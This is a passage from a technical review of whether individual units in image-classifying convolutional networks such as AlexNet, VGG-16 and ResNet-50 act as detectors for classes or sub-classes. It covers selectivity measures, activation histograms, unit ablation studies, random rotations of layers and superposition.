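But perfection is a demanding standard, because a single strongly activating picture among more than 700,000 from other classes can make the score very low. Even the units in AlexNet's layer fc8, which compute its class scores, averaged only about 5%. The fc8 unit trained to detect goldfinches scored 8.4%, although almost all goldfinch pictures activated it more than most other images did. A low score in conv5 therefore does not rule out a useful but imperfect sub-class unit.

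Gale and colleagues also asked 333 people to judge images that an algorithm had generated to activate each unit strongly. At least 80% of the participants saw a common object, animal or place in the images for only 4.3% of conv5 channels. Their name for it matched the class with the highest top-class selectivity about a third of the time. The instructions asked for simple names, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish", so the answers could not identify a sub-class.

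*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* later made a broader comparison that added Network Dissection to these measures. It again found that the measures give different estimates, and attributed some of the disagreement about selective units to these differences.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which cites work by Gale and colleagues, still used the index because it resembles many other measures, is easy to compute, and is differentiable, which allowed the researchers to raise or lower selectivity during training. They also checked their method with a second measure. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* had also repeated its analyses with mutual information, which also detects units that carry information about several classes, and found much the same results.

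These checks make the studies' general conclusions more reliable, but they do not resolve the objection that a unit can have a high index without detecting any class. Both papers acknowledge a different weakness, which is that the index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class.

The choice of measure still affects results in recent work. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in five convolutional layers, including the last, of a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they scored each position of a channel's map separately, up to 20% of positions counted as face-selective under one measure, but never more than 3% under the other three. The first measure required only that the response to faces be about twice as strong as the response to other images.

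When each map was reduced to a single number, d-prime, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the activations, gave the highest share of face-selective channels, up to 35%. Using a map's average consistently gave fewer selective channels than using its maximum. The measures agreed better in deeper layers of a trained network, but not well enough to compare counts of selective units from studies that used different formulas or cut-offs.

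### Two peaks or a gradual slope

None of these scores shows whether a unit is close to two-valued, as a symbol should be. The unit in the first example, whose activation for apples is always 0 or 50, has a mean of 10 for that class, but so does a unit whose activations for apples are spread evenly between 0 and 20. A histogram distinguishes the two, because it has peaks at 0 and 50 for the first unit and no peaks for the second.

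How clearly the peak at 50 shows up depends on which images the histogram includes. If cut apples are a fifth of one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they make up only 0.02% of the dataset. In a histogram of all 1.2 million images, the peak at 50 would contain about 240 images and be almost invisible beside the peak at 0, whereas it would contain a fifth of the images in a histogram of apples alone.

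Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that activations over a whole dataset have a single peak and decline smoothly towards high values. This fits a graded unit, but a sub-class unit with a tiny second peak could look much the same at that scale.

The researchers examined the distribution to interpret a large version of the prediction test described earlier, in which people choose the more activating of two new images. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the two images came from the extremes of a unit's activation range, but accuracy fell sharply for units in ResNet-50 when the images came from around the 99th percentile. The units came from layers throughout the network, not just the last convolutional layer.

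This drop is less informative about rare symbols, because a perfect cut-apple unit would be inactive by the 99th percentile of ImageNet, where about 12,000 images activate the unit more strongly. Participants could then only guess. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether units active for fewer images are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relation.

*Filtered Batch Normalization* (Horváth and Al-afandi, 2020) reports the distribution of values in one randomly chosen channel of the last convolutional layer. The network was a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's values. Horváth and Al-afandi recorded the channel's values at all positions of the map for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, before the network sets negative values to zero. Nearly all values followed a bell curve, but a few were extremely high. The channel reached more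 than 14 standard deviations above its mean in 51 images, all of which showed people with masks.

This looks more like a symbol than most of the evidence from AlexNet, since the extreme activations are rare, very strong and consistent in meaning. But the cut-off of 14 standard deviations is arbitrary, and Horváth and Al-afandi describe the extreme values as outliers, not as a second peak. They do not report how many pictures of masks stayed below the cut-off, so the channel's recall is unknown. The images above the cut-off must come from at least two output classes, because the validation set has only 50 images per class. ImageNet has separate classes for gas masks and ski masks, for example, so this channel may detect something that several classes share.

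Gale and colleagues plotted a histogram of activations within one class, though for a unit in fc6. Of the 100 images that activated this unit most strongly, 95 showed Monarch butterflies. The unit is a Monarch detector by the usual standard of 75% precision, but its activations for Monarchs covered the entire range. The most common value was exactly 0, for 72 Monarch pictures (5.8%), and the mean was 39.2. The example images at zero, the mean and the maximum were all recognisable as Monarchs.

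The unit seems to respond to Monarchs in varying degrees, rather than to just one view of them. A unit for one view could have equally high precision and also not respond to many Monarchs, but its activations should show a clear gap between pictures with that view and pictures without it. This unit also had activations in between.

The clearest on/off pattern comes from a network that recognises faces. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) plotted histograms for five randomly selected units and found that each was at or near zero for about half of all images and had larger, varying values for the other half. For a given person, some units were active in every image, and others were almost always silent. A unit that is active for half of all images works more like one digit in a long code, and does not stand for any one person or variety of face.

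Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the strength of an activation matters. They used AlexNet's activations to classify images and detect objects in other datasets, then replaced every activation above zero with a single "on" value. Performance barely fell, which suggests that the exact activation levels carried little of the information needed for these tasks. But with a threshold of zero, even the faintest response counts as "on". The fc6 unit would count as "on" for 94% of the pictures in the Monarch class, including many that activate it only weakly.

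## Which units a class depends on

Strong activations show what a unit responds to, but the network may make little use of the unit. If a unit is a symbol for cut apples, the score for "apple" must depend on it whenever the picture shows a cut apple. Researchers test for this dependence by reading the weights of the classifier head or by removing units, but so far they have mostly tested whole classes.

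### Ranking units by head weight

In a network with average pooling and a linear head, unit i adds w_ki a_i to the score of class k. Zhou and colleagues (2015), who traced class scores back to image regions, ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by w_ki for each class and called the highest-ranked ones its class-specific units. They used a modified AlexNet, with extra convolutional layers and average pooling in place of the fully connected layers, and trained one copy on ImageNet and another on scenes.

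For "Lakeland terrier", the top units detected dog faces and body fur. For "living room", they detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and for "classroom", blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues compared this to a bag of words, in which each unit is a word and a combination of words identifies the class. These units mostly stand for things that appear together in one picture. Whole and cut apples, by contrast, usually appear in separate pictures. The fireplace unit comes closest to a sub-class unit, since many living rooms have no fireplace.

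Ranking units by weight does not account for how often they are active. Suppose a fifth of all apple pictures show cut apples. A cut-apple unit with a weight of 2 and an activation of 3 adds 6 to the score of each cut apple, or 1.2 on average over all apples. A unit with a weight of 1 and an activation of 3 on every apple adds 3 on average. The cut-apple unit ranks higher by weight but lower by average contribution, and neither ranking shows that it responds to only some apples. Detecting this requires comparing w_ki a_i across pictures.

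A unit's effect on the classification also depends on its weights for the competing classes. If class j is the closest competitor, unit i adds (w_ki − w_ji) a_i to the lead of class k over class j. A unit with equal weights for "apple" and "orange" does nothing to separate the two, however large those weights are.

*An interpretation of the final fully connected layer* (Siddhartha, 2022) proposes separating a class's positive weights from its negative ones and then splitting each group repeatedly. According to the paper, the weights at the end of the positive branch belong to units that detect the most distinctive feature of the class, and those at the end of the negative branch belong to units that detect the most confusing feature. In a ResNet-34 example for the class "hog", the positive branch highlighted the animal and the negative branch highlighted parts of a fence.

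Siddhartha uses "sub-class" to mean the positive group of weights, not a set of images, and neither branch corresponds to one variety of hog. The evidence consists of highlighted pictures that Siddhartha interpreted by eye, without testing what happens when the units are removed.

### Removing one unit at a time

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether highly selective units matter more to a network than other units. It used a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers set one unit's activation to zero at a time, measured how much the loss on test images changed, and compared this change with the unit's selectivity index.

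Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to be less important. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The researchers suggested that selective units might even harm performance and that studying them might be misleading.

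However, the overall loss averages over all classes, so removing a sub-class unit can hardly change it. If removing a unit made the network misclassify every cut apple in the earlier ImageNet example, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, made a similar objection about whole classes. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom".

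These figures are compatible because a drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points, and the two classes account for 38 of them. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Part of that last result could be chance, since the largest of 365 drops would be high even if the drops were random. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random combinations of units. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing one of these combinations hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did. Single units therefore have a special role for some classes.

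The study also explained the earlier result by showing that, in the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a more selective unit hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more. A simple model used a unit's selectivity scores for all classes to predict which class would be hurt most by removing that unit. It was right for 38% of the units in networks that were not used to train it, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

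But Zhou and colleagues did not break down the losses within a class. The 15-point loss for "bedroom" may come from one recognisable variety, such as bedrooms where the bed fills most of the picture, or from bedrooms of every kind that the network had classified correctly by only a small margin.

### Twenty units for one scene

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier in which they had found the airplane unit. For each class, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images. They removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on other images, without retraining it. They measured balanced accuracy at telling one class from all the others, for which guessing gives 50%.

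The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in conv5_3 | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the first three figures mean that it recognises about 63%, 28% and 7% of ski resorts. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

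Attacks on the network gave further evidence that these units matter. An attack changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. In 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were the ones most important to the correct class and to the class the network wrongly chose. This evidence supports the ranking and doesn't depend on removing units.

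A class therefore depends on a few units in this layer, but those units do not necessarily divide it into sub-classes. Snow, mountains, houses and trees often appear in the same picture of a ski resort, and the network may need to detect several of them at once. But some of the 20 units could matter only for certain ski resorts, such as those without houses. Bau and colleagues measured accuracy for the class as a whole, so their results do not distinguish these possibilities.

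They also found that units important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none. A sub-class unit, such as one for cut apples, would matter mainly to one class, "apple". But even a perfect sub-class unit could have matched poorly, because the concept list had no terms for varieties of one scene. The result is therefore not clear evidence against sub-class units.

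### Changing a unit and redrawing the picture

*Linking in Style* used an image generator to show what single units control, and also measured how much ResNet-50's predictions depend on them. For 100 generated pictures of each of five dog breeds, the researchers changed one of the 2,048 pooled activations, redrew the picture with the generator, and gave the result to the classifier. They called a unit relevant to a breed if this changed the breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average.

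Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few were relevant to several. One unit was relevant to most of the breeds, and changing it altered visible features such as colour or snout length, sometimes enough to change the network's classification. No single unit was relevant to Border Collies by this standard.

An average change of 0.15 could mean a change of 0.15 in every picture, or 0.75 in a fifth of them and none in the rest. Only the second pattern would suggest a sub-class unit. Redrawing the picture also changes other units, so the result does not isolate the effect of one unit, which the head weights already give.

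The method would still be useful for testing sub-classes, because a researcher could generate pictures of both varieties and change the same unit in each. However, the researchers caution that image generators do not yet capture the full diversity of real pictures, so rare varieties may be missing.

### A decision tree in place of the head

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, reported that small subsets of neurons are "entirely responsible" for classification into specific classes. They used a method from *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, by Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, which replaces the fully connected layers of a trained network with a decision tree. The tree learns to reproduce the network's predictions from the activations of the last convolutional layer. Each branching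 point computes a weighted sum of these activations and sends the image left if the sum is at least zero and right otherwise. A penalty during training sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

In an extended version of the paper, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe a tree for LeNet-5, a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The network's last convolutional layer has 16 channels with 5 × 5 values each. The tree treats these 400 values separately, so a "neuron" in this study is one position in a channel, not a whole channel. The tree misclassified 11.7% of test pictures, about one percentage point more than the network. One branching point separated sneakers from bags using only 32 of the 400 values.

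They also tested the original network by keeping only the activations that had nonzero weights at a chosen branching point, setting the rest to zero, and passing the result through the original fully connected layers. The network could then recognise only certain classes. Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they kept 20 units, but this one used a much smaller network and kept positions instead of channels.

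The size of these subsets depends partly on the training settings. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán reduced the number of nonzero weights from about 5,000 to 220 by changing how the penalty applied to different parts of the tree, while the test error stayed broadly similar. A small subset may therefore be enough to reproduce the network's answers even if the network uses many more activations.

The tree had 12 endpoints for ten classes, so it split some classes. Most bags shared one endpoint, but 359 had their own endpoint among the shoes. These bags could be a sub-class, since the labels do not distinguish them from other bags. The branching point that separates them from sneakers uses the area where a bag has its upper left corner and a shoe usually has a gap.

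But this separation uses a weighted sum of 32 values, so it does not tie these bags to a single unit. The bags may also have little in common except that earlier branching points failed to separate them from shoes. The corner does matter for at least one bag that the network had mistaken for a sneaker. When Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew in the missing corner, both the network and the tree classified the bag correctly.

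### A two-way test for whole and cut apples

The sub-class claim implies something more specific than any of these experiments tested. If unit 1 stands for whole apples and unit 2 for cut apples, removing unit 1 should make the classifier worse at recognizing whole apples but not cut ones, and removing unit 2 should do the reverse.

A researcher cannot test whether a unit acts as a symbol for a sub-class by measuring only the overall accuracy for "apple". Suppose two networks each classify 80 whole apples and 20 cut apples correctly, and the researcher removes one unit from each network.

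| What the removed unit responds to | Whole apples still correct | Cut apples still correct | All apples still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut apples only | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| All apples | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |

Both networks lose 20 points for "apple", but only the first has lost a sub-class unit. The second has lost a unit that helped with every apple, and it now misclassifies the apples it previously got right by only a small margin.

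Measuring accuracy separately for whole and cut apples is better, but a drop in accuracy for only one kind after removing a unit is not enough to show that the unit is specific to that kind. Suppose whole apples have a score of 10, cut apples have a score of 6, and the strongest competing class has a score of 5. If a unit adds 2 to the score of every apple, removing it lowers the scores to 8 and 4, so the network misclassifies every cut apple and no whole ones. This happens because cut apples are harder for this network, and removing almost any useful unit would affect their accuracy first. Comparing the scores would show that the unit contributes equally to both kinds. Finding a second unit whose removal reduces accuracy for whole apples but not cut ones would rule out the explanation that cut apples are just harder.

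The test should also include other classes. A unit for cut fruit would pass the test on apples, but removing it would also affect cut lemons.

A literature search found no study that had run this two-way test, though the closest work did part of it. Alsallakh and colleagues reported that cut and full apples activate different feature detectors, but they based this on the activations. *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* matched single units to known sub-classes by counting which unit was most active. The ablation studies removed units but measured the damage for whole classes rather than sub-classes.

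The test would be easy to run on the ResNet-18 that learned airplanes and dogs under one label, because its head is linear. For each unit, a researcher could compute the average of w_ki a_i over the airplane images and over the dog images. A unit that stands for airplanes would have a large average for airplanes and an average near zero for dogs.

### Unnatural activations and redundant units

Removing a unit can cause damage unrelated to the unit's meaning. The later layers learn from combinations of activations that real images produce. Removing the cut-apple unit when the network processes a picture of a cut apple may give those layers a combination that never occurs otherwise, and they may respond unpredictably.

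The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared setting channels to zero with setting each position of a channel's map to its average over the training images. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the average did significantly more damage. The choice would hardly matter for a unit that responds only to a rare sub-class. If its activation is 3 for one image in 5,000 and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.0006. The choice matters more for a unit that is active for half of all images.

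Unnatural combinations of activations are not a problem in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because only averaging and a linear layer follow it. AlexNet and VGG-16 have three fully connected layers after their last convolutional layer, so some of the damage that Bau and colleagues measured may come from unnatural combinations.

The 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero. This sets the channel's output to zero in AlexNet, but in a ResNet, doing it to the last filter alone would leave the contributions of earlier blocks in place. Setting the channel's final activation to zero removes those contributions too.

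Redundancy causes the opposite error by making important units look unimportant. Suppose two units both respond to cut apples, each adds 6 to the score for "apple", and the strongest competing class scores 5. Removing either unit leaves a score of 6, so the network still classifies every cut apple correctly, but removing both leaves 0. With a linear head, the drop in score shows each unit's contribution even when accuracy does not change. With several layers after the unit, the other unit may compensate for its removal, so the score may also drop by less than the unit's contribution.

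Removing many units from a network often has little effect on its accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a quarter of the filters from single layers of VGG-19, and in one convolutional layer accuracy barely changed. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) removed half the units in a layer and found that some classes lost much more accuracy than others. The paper suggests that a class that loses little accuracy may need less of the network's capacity, or that more units may carry the same information about it.

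Training with dropout can increase redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so a network performs better if it keeps copies of important information. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the channels in conv5, removing any single channel afterwards did much less damage to performance on the worst-affected class. Information about each class was spread over more units, and fewer units matched a labelled concept.

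Removing units in groups can show what a class depends on even when units are redundant. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. The same procedure could be used to look for the units that the network depends on to recognize cut apples.

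But a group can pass the test even if none of its members is a sub-class unit, as with the 400 units in the earlier example that each differed only slightly between whole and cut apples. To limit this problem, researchers could choose the units on one set of images and test them on another, as Bau and colleagues did for classes, and report how the damage grows with each unit removed. If removing one or two units causes most of the damage, they are plausible sub-class units. If the damage builds up gradually over hundreds, the distinction between whole and cut apples is spread across the group.

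## Single units compared with directions and groups of units

In the example of 400 units that each respond slightly differently to whole and cut apples, no single unit separates the two kinds, but a weighted sum of all 400 does. This weighted sum is a direction, and researchers can treat it as one feature. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The sub-class claim depends on this special case, so supporting it requires a reason why features should line up with single units, which a linear head does not provide.

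### The apple example after a rotation

Suppose a researcher multiplies ResNet-50's vector of pooled activations, a, by a rotation matrix Q, so that each new coordinate mixes the old ones. The researcher also multiplies the weight vector w_k of each class by Q. Every class score stays the same, because rotating two vectors together does not change their product:

(Q w_k) · (Q a) + b_k = w_k · a + b_k

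For the two apple units from the first section, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

u = (a_1 + a_2) / √2 and v = (a_2 − a_1) / √2

| Image | Unit 1 (whole) | Unit 2 (cut) | u | v | Score for "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole apple | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | −2.12 | 6 |
| Cut apple | 0 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 6 |
| Both in one picture | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 | 12 |
| No apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

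The weights for "apple" change from 2 and 2 to 2.83 and 0, so the score is now 2.83 times u. The coordinate u represents "apple", and the sign of v distinguishes whole apples from cut ones. Neither coordinate is a sub-class unit, but the classifier's outputs are the same as before.

Ablation measures the contribution of a feature the researcher has already chosen, so it does not settle which description is right. In the same network, a researcher can remove either a unit or a direction from the original activations. Removing unit 2 lowers the score of a cut apple from 6 to 0, while removing the direction v changes no "apple" score.

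### Why the rectifier may favour single units

The last step before the average in ResNet-50 is a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. It acts on each unit separately, so it treats units differently from other directions. If v were a unit, the rectifier would change its value for whole apples from −2.12 to 0, and v would respond only to cut apples. A second unit that computed −v would respond only to whole apples, so the rectifier would have turned one signed feature into two sub-class units.

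The rectifier rules out negative values, but it still allows one unit to respond to several sub-classes. Suppose one unit responds with 3 to whole apples and 1 to cut ones, and another does the reverse. All these responses are positive, so neither unit is off for either kind of apple, and with a weight of 1.5 on each unit, both kinds still score 6.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* uses the term "privileged basis" for a layer in which something makes features more likely to line up with single units. The rectifier makes such alignment plausible in the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, but only experiments can show the extent to which it occurs.

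### Random directions and rotated layers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an early comparison of single units with random directions, using AlexNet and a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They collected the images with the highest activation for each unit and the highest weighted sum of activations for each direction.

The top images for single units and for random directions looked equally coherent. In the digit network, the top images for one unit were a mixture of 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke, while those for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents. They judged the images by eye and gave no counts. Their introduction refers to the last feature layer,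 but they do not name the layer they used in AlexNet.

Random directions can have coherent top images because images of the same kind have similar activations across the layer, and one kind usually lies furthest along any given direction. In the apple example, whole apples reach 3 × cos 30° = 2.6 along a direction 30 degrees away from unit 1, and cut apples reach 3 × sin 30° = 1.5, so the top images are all whole apples. Coherent top images are therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role, but the experiment does not show that units and random directions are alike in other respects.

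*Network Dissection* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion using the overlap score between activations and labelled concepts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues extended the experiment in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They randomly rotated the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, to get 256 new channels, each a mixture of all the old ones. They then counted how many different concepts matched at least one channel.

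The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. The researchers also repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and one on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts fell in both, and it fell more in the scene network, which had matched more before the rotation.

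The rotation kept the information that the rest of the network needed. Zhou and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers of the network, which classifies 365 kinds of scene, once on the original activations and once on the rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

In a random rotation of 256 channels, each original channel has a typical weight of about 1/16 in each new one. A channel that detects lamps would therefore make up only a small part of any new channel, mixed with 255 others. The original channels matched about five times as many concepts as the new ones. If training placed concepts in arbitrary directions, the original channels would match no more concepts than the new ones, so this result is good evidence that training lines up many concepts with single units.

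One example shows how this result can agree with that of Szegedy and colleagues. A mixed channel from the rotated layer seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked highly consistent. Over the whole dataset, however, it overlapped less with heads than the best original channel did, a difference that could not be seen from the top images alone.

The experiment compares units with random directions, not with the best directions. Its list of concepts has almost no terms for varieties of one output class, so the result applies to concepts such as lamps and heads but not directly to sub-classes. Researchers could repeat the experiment on the ResNet-18 that learned airplanes and dogs under one label, counting the units that separate airplanes from dogs before and after a rotation.

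Training choices also affect the result. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts in AlexNet. They suspect the rescaling lets training rotate the channels more freely. However, ResNet-152 also uses batch normalisation, and its last convolutional layer matched more concepts than that of any other network they compared, so the effect may depend on the architecture.

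### How many units a class needs

Even if concepts tend to line up with units, one class or concept may need several of them. Agrawal and colleagues, who found only a few units in AlexNet's conv5 that resembled grandmother cells, also measured how many channels it takes to recognise each of 20 kinds of object. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier on the maximum activation of all 256 channels and ranked the channels by the size of their weights. They trained new classifiers on only the top few channels. The table gives the number of channels needed to reach 50% and 90% of the performance with all 256, for an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet.

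| Object | Channels for 50% | Channels for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues took these numbers as evidence of a distributed code. But a class would also need several units if each unit stood for a sub-class. If one unit responded to whole apples and another to cut apples, a classifier would need both to recognise all apples. "Dog" and "bird" are also much broader than ImageNet's classes, which include many breeds and species, so 30 channels for "dog" could reflect units for different breeds. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether each added channel helps the classifier recognise a distinct kind of dog or helps a little with every dog.

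Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most useful channels for each pair of objects. Two random sets of 50 would share about 20% of their channels. The real sets generally overlapped little, and related objects were more likely to share channels. The researchers again saw this as a sign of a distributed code, but the results fit an intermediate arrangement better, in which a class uses dozens of units and shares some of them with related classes. In a fully distributed code, each unit helps represent many things, so the sets should overlap a great deal.

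About 28% of conv5 activations were above zero, or about 70 of the 256 channels at each position. A strict localist code would have far fewer active units. In the on/off test described earlier, the average precision of a classifier that used conv5 fell from 65.6% to 60.8%. With fc6, the next layer, it fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the information in conv5 is therefore in which channels are active and where, but exact activation levels matter more in conv5 than in the fully connected layers.

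### Concepts that share units

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single unit for a concept with a weighted combination of all units in the layer. It used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and images with labels for 1,189 concepts, 682 of which were also outlined. The first task was to mark the positions that showed the concept. Each unit counted as "on" at the 0.5% of positions where it was most active, and the combination added up the weights of the units that were on. The second task was to detect whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image, using a linear classifier on the pooled activations.

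In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in the first task and 88.1% in the second. High percentages are expected here, because a combination can always copy the best unit by giving all the others a weight of zero. With enough training images, it should almost never do worse. Most of the concepts for which it did worse had very few training images or covered a tiny part of the picture.

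The number of units needed varied with the task and the kind of concept. For locating a concept within an image, average performance peaked with 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present took up to 50 units for most kinds of concept, but only about 15 for scenes.

Fong and Vedaldi found that even the best single unit for "dog" or "train" had no overlap with the object in many pictures that contained it, often because no activation passed the threshold. They concluded that a single unit does not respond strongly and consistently to a concept. A unit for one variety of dog would produce the same pattern, since it would miss all the other dogs. Comparing the pictures the unit missed with those it detected would show whether they differ visibly.

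Some units also responded to several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* lists 13 conv5 channels, out of 256, that had an overlap score above 15% for more than one concept. The table shows four of them.

| Channel | Concepts, with overlap scores |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep (21%), horse (21%), cow (20%) |
| 109 | dog (19%), cat (17%) |
| 55 | tunnel (21%), washer (18%) |
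| 248 | labyrinth (28%), swirly (18%), bicycle (18%), steering wheel (15%), paisley (15%) |

Some of these channels may have a single meaning that is missing from the concept list. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that channel 66 responds to the torso of a farm animal and channel 248 to circular, swirling patterns. If so, each channel has a consistent meaning, but that meaning is broader than any output class or applies to images from several classes, so the channel does not stand for a sub-class.

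Their overlap score covers only pictures that contain the concept, so a channel that responds to round shapes everywhere can still score well for washing machines. In one example from the supplement, the best channel for "train" responded more strongly to 26 other pictures than to any picture of a train.

In conv5, a unit's own overlap score correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82% of concepts. So the unit that best matches a concept alone is usually also an important member of the group, and other units add to it or correct it.

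Fong and Vedaldi also treated each concept's list of weights as a vector, and added and subtracted these vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If this arithmetic worked reliably, "apple" plus "sliced" might give a direction for cut apples even though no unit responds to them.

### More features than units

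Fong and Vedaldi's main argument for combinations of channels is that a network may need to represent many more concepts than a layer has channels, so it cannot use a separate channel for each concept.

The same argument also applies to sub-classes. AlexNet has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer and VGG-16 has 512, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Neither layer could have a separate unit for every class, let alone for two varieties of each. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so two sub-class units for every class would leave only 48 channels for everything else. All three networks could have sub-class units for some classes, but AlexNet and VGG-16 have too few channels in this layer to represent ImageNet's classes this way in general.

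A network can represent more features than it has units by using directions that are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with only two units could represent cut apples with the activations (3, 0), tennis courts with (0, 3) and fish with (2.12, 2.12). A later unit can detect fish by computing (a_1 + a_2)/√2, subtracting 2.12 and applying a rectifier. The first step gives 3 for fish and 2.12 for each of the other two, so the unit outputs 0.88 for fish and 0 for the others.

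This works only if the features rarely appear together. A picture with a cut apple and a tennis court has the activations (3, 3), and the fish detector responds with 2.12, more strongly than it does to a real fish. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that features in superposition would interfere with each other in a purely linear network, and that networks use nonlinear steps such as the rectifier to limit this interference. ResNet-50 has no further rectifier between the pooled activations and the class scores, so any remaining interference directly affects the scores. This may make superposition more harmful in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer than in those of AlexNet and VGG-16.

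In the example, both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 responds to cut apples and fish and unit 2 to tennis courts and fish. But units can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two units each respond with 3 to one feature and 1 to another, both are mixed even though there are only two features. We therefore can't tell how many features a layer represents from finding a mixed unit, such as one in AlexNet's layer fc6 for which Nguyen and colleagues always got a picture that merged a yellow dog with a bathtub.

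An experiment with wider layers gives more direct evidence. Zhou, Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with average pooling and a linear head, and increased conv5 from 256 to 768 channels. Units in the wider layer matched many more concepts, although accuracy at classifying 365 kinds of scene was about the same. This fits the idea that concepts have to share units when a layer has too few. But widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. The researchers suggest that AlexNet could not separate more concepts, or that more would not have helped it classify scenes.

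### Splitting one unit's images into directions

If a polysemantic unit combines several features, it may be possible to find a separate direction for each. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* does this in four steps:

1. Take the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Measure how far apart these images are in the pooled activations of the whole layer, and group images that lie within a chosen distance.
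3. Remove outliers and groups with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations of each remaining group, and use the average as the direction for that group, called a concept vector.

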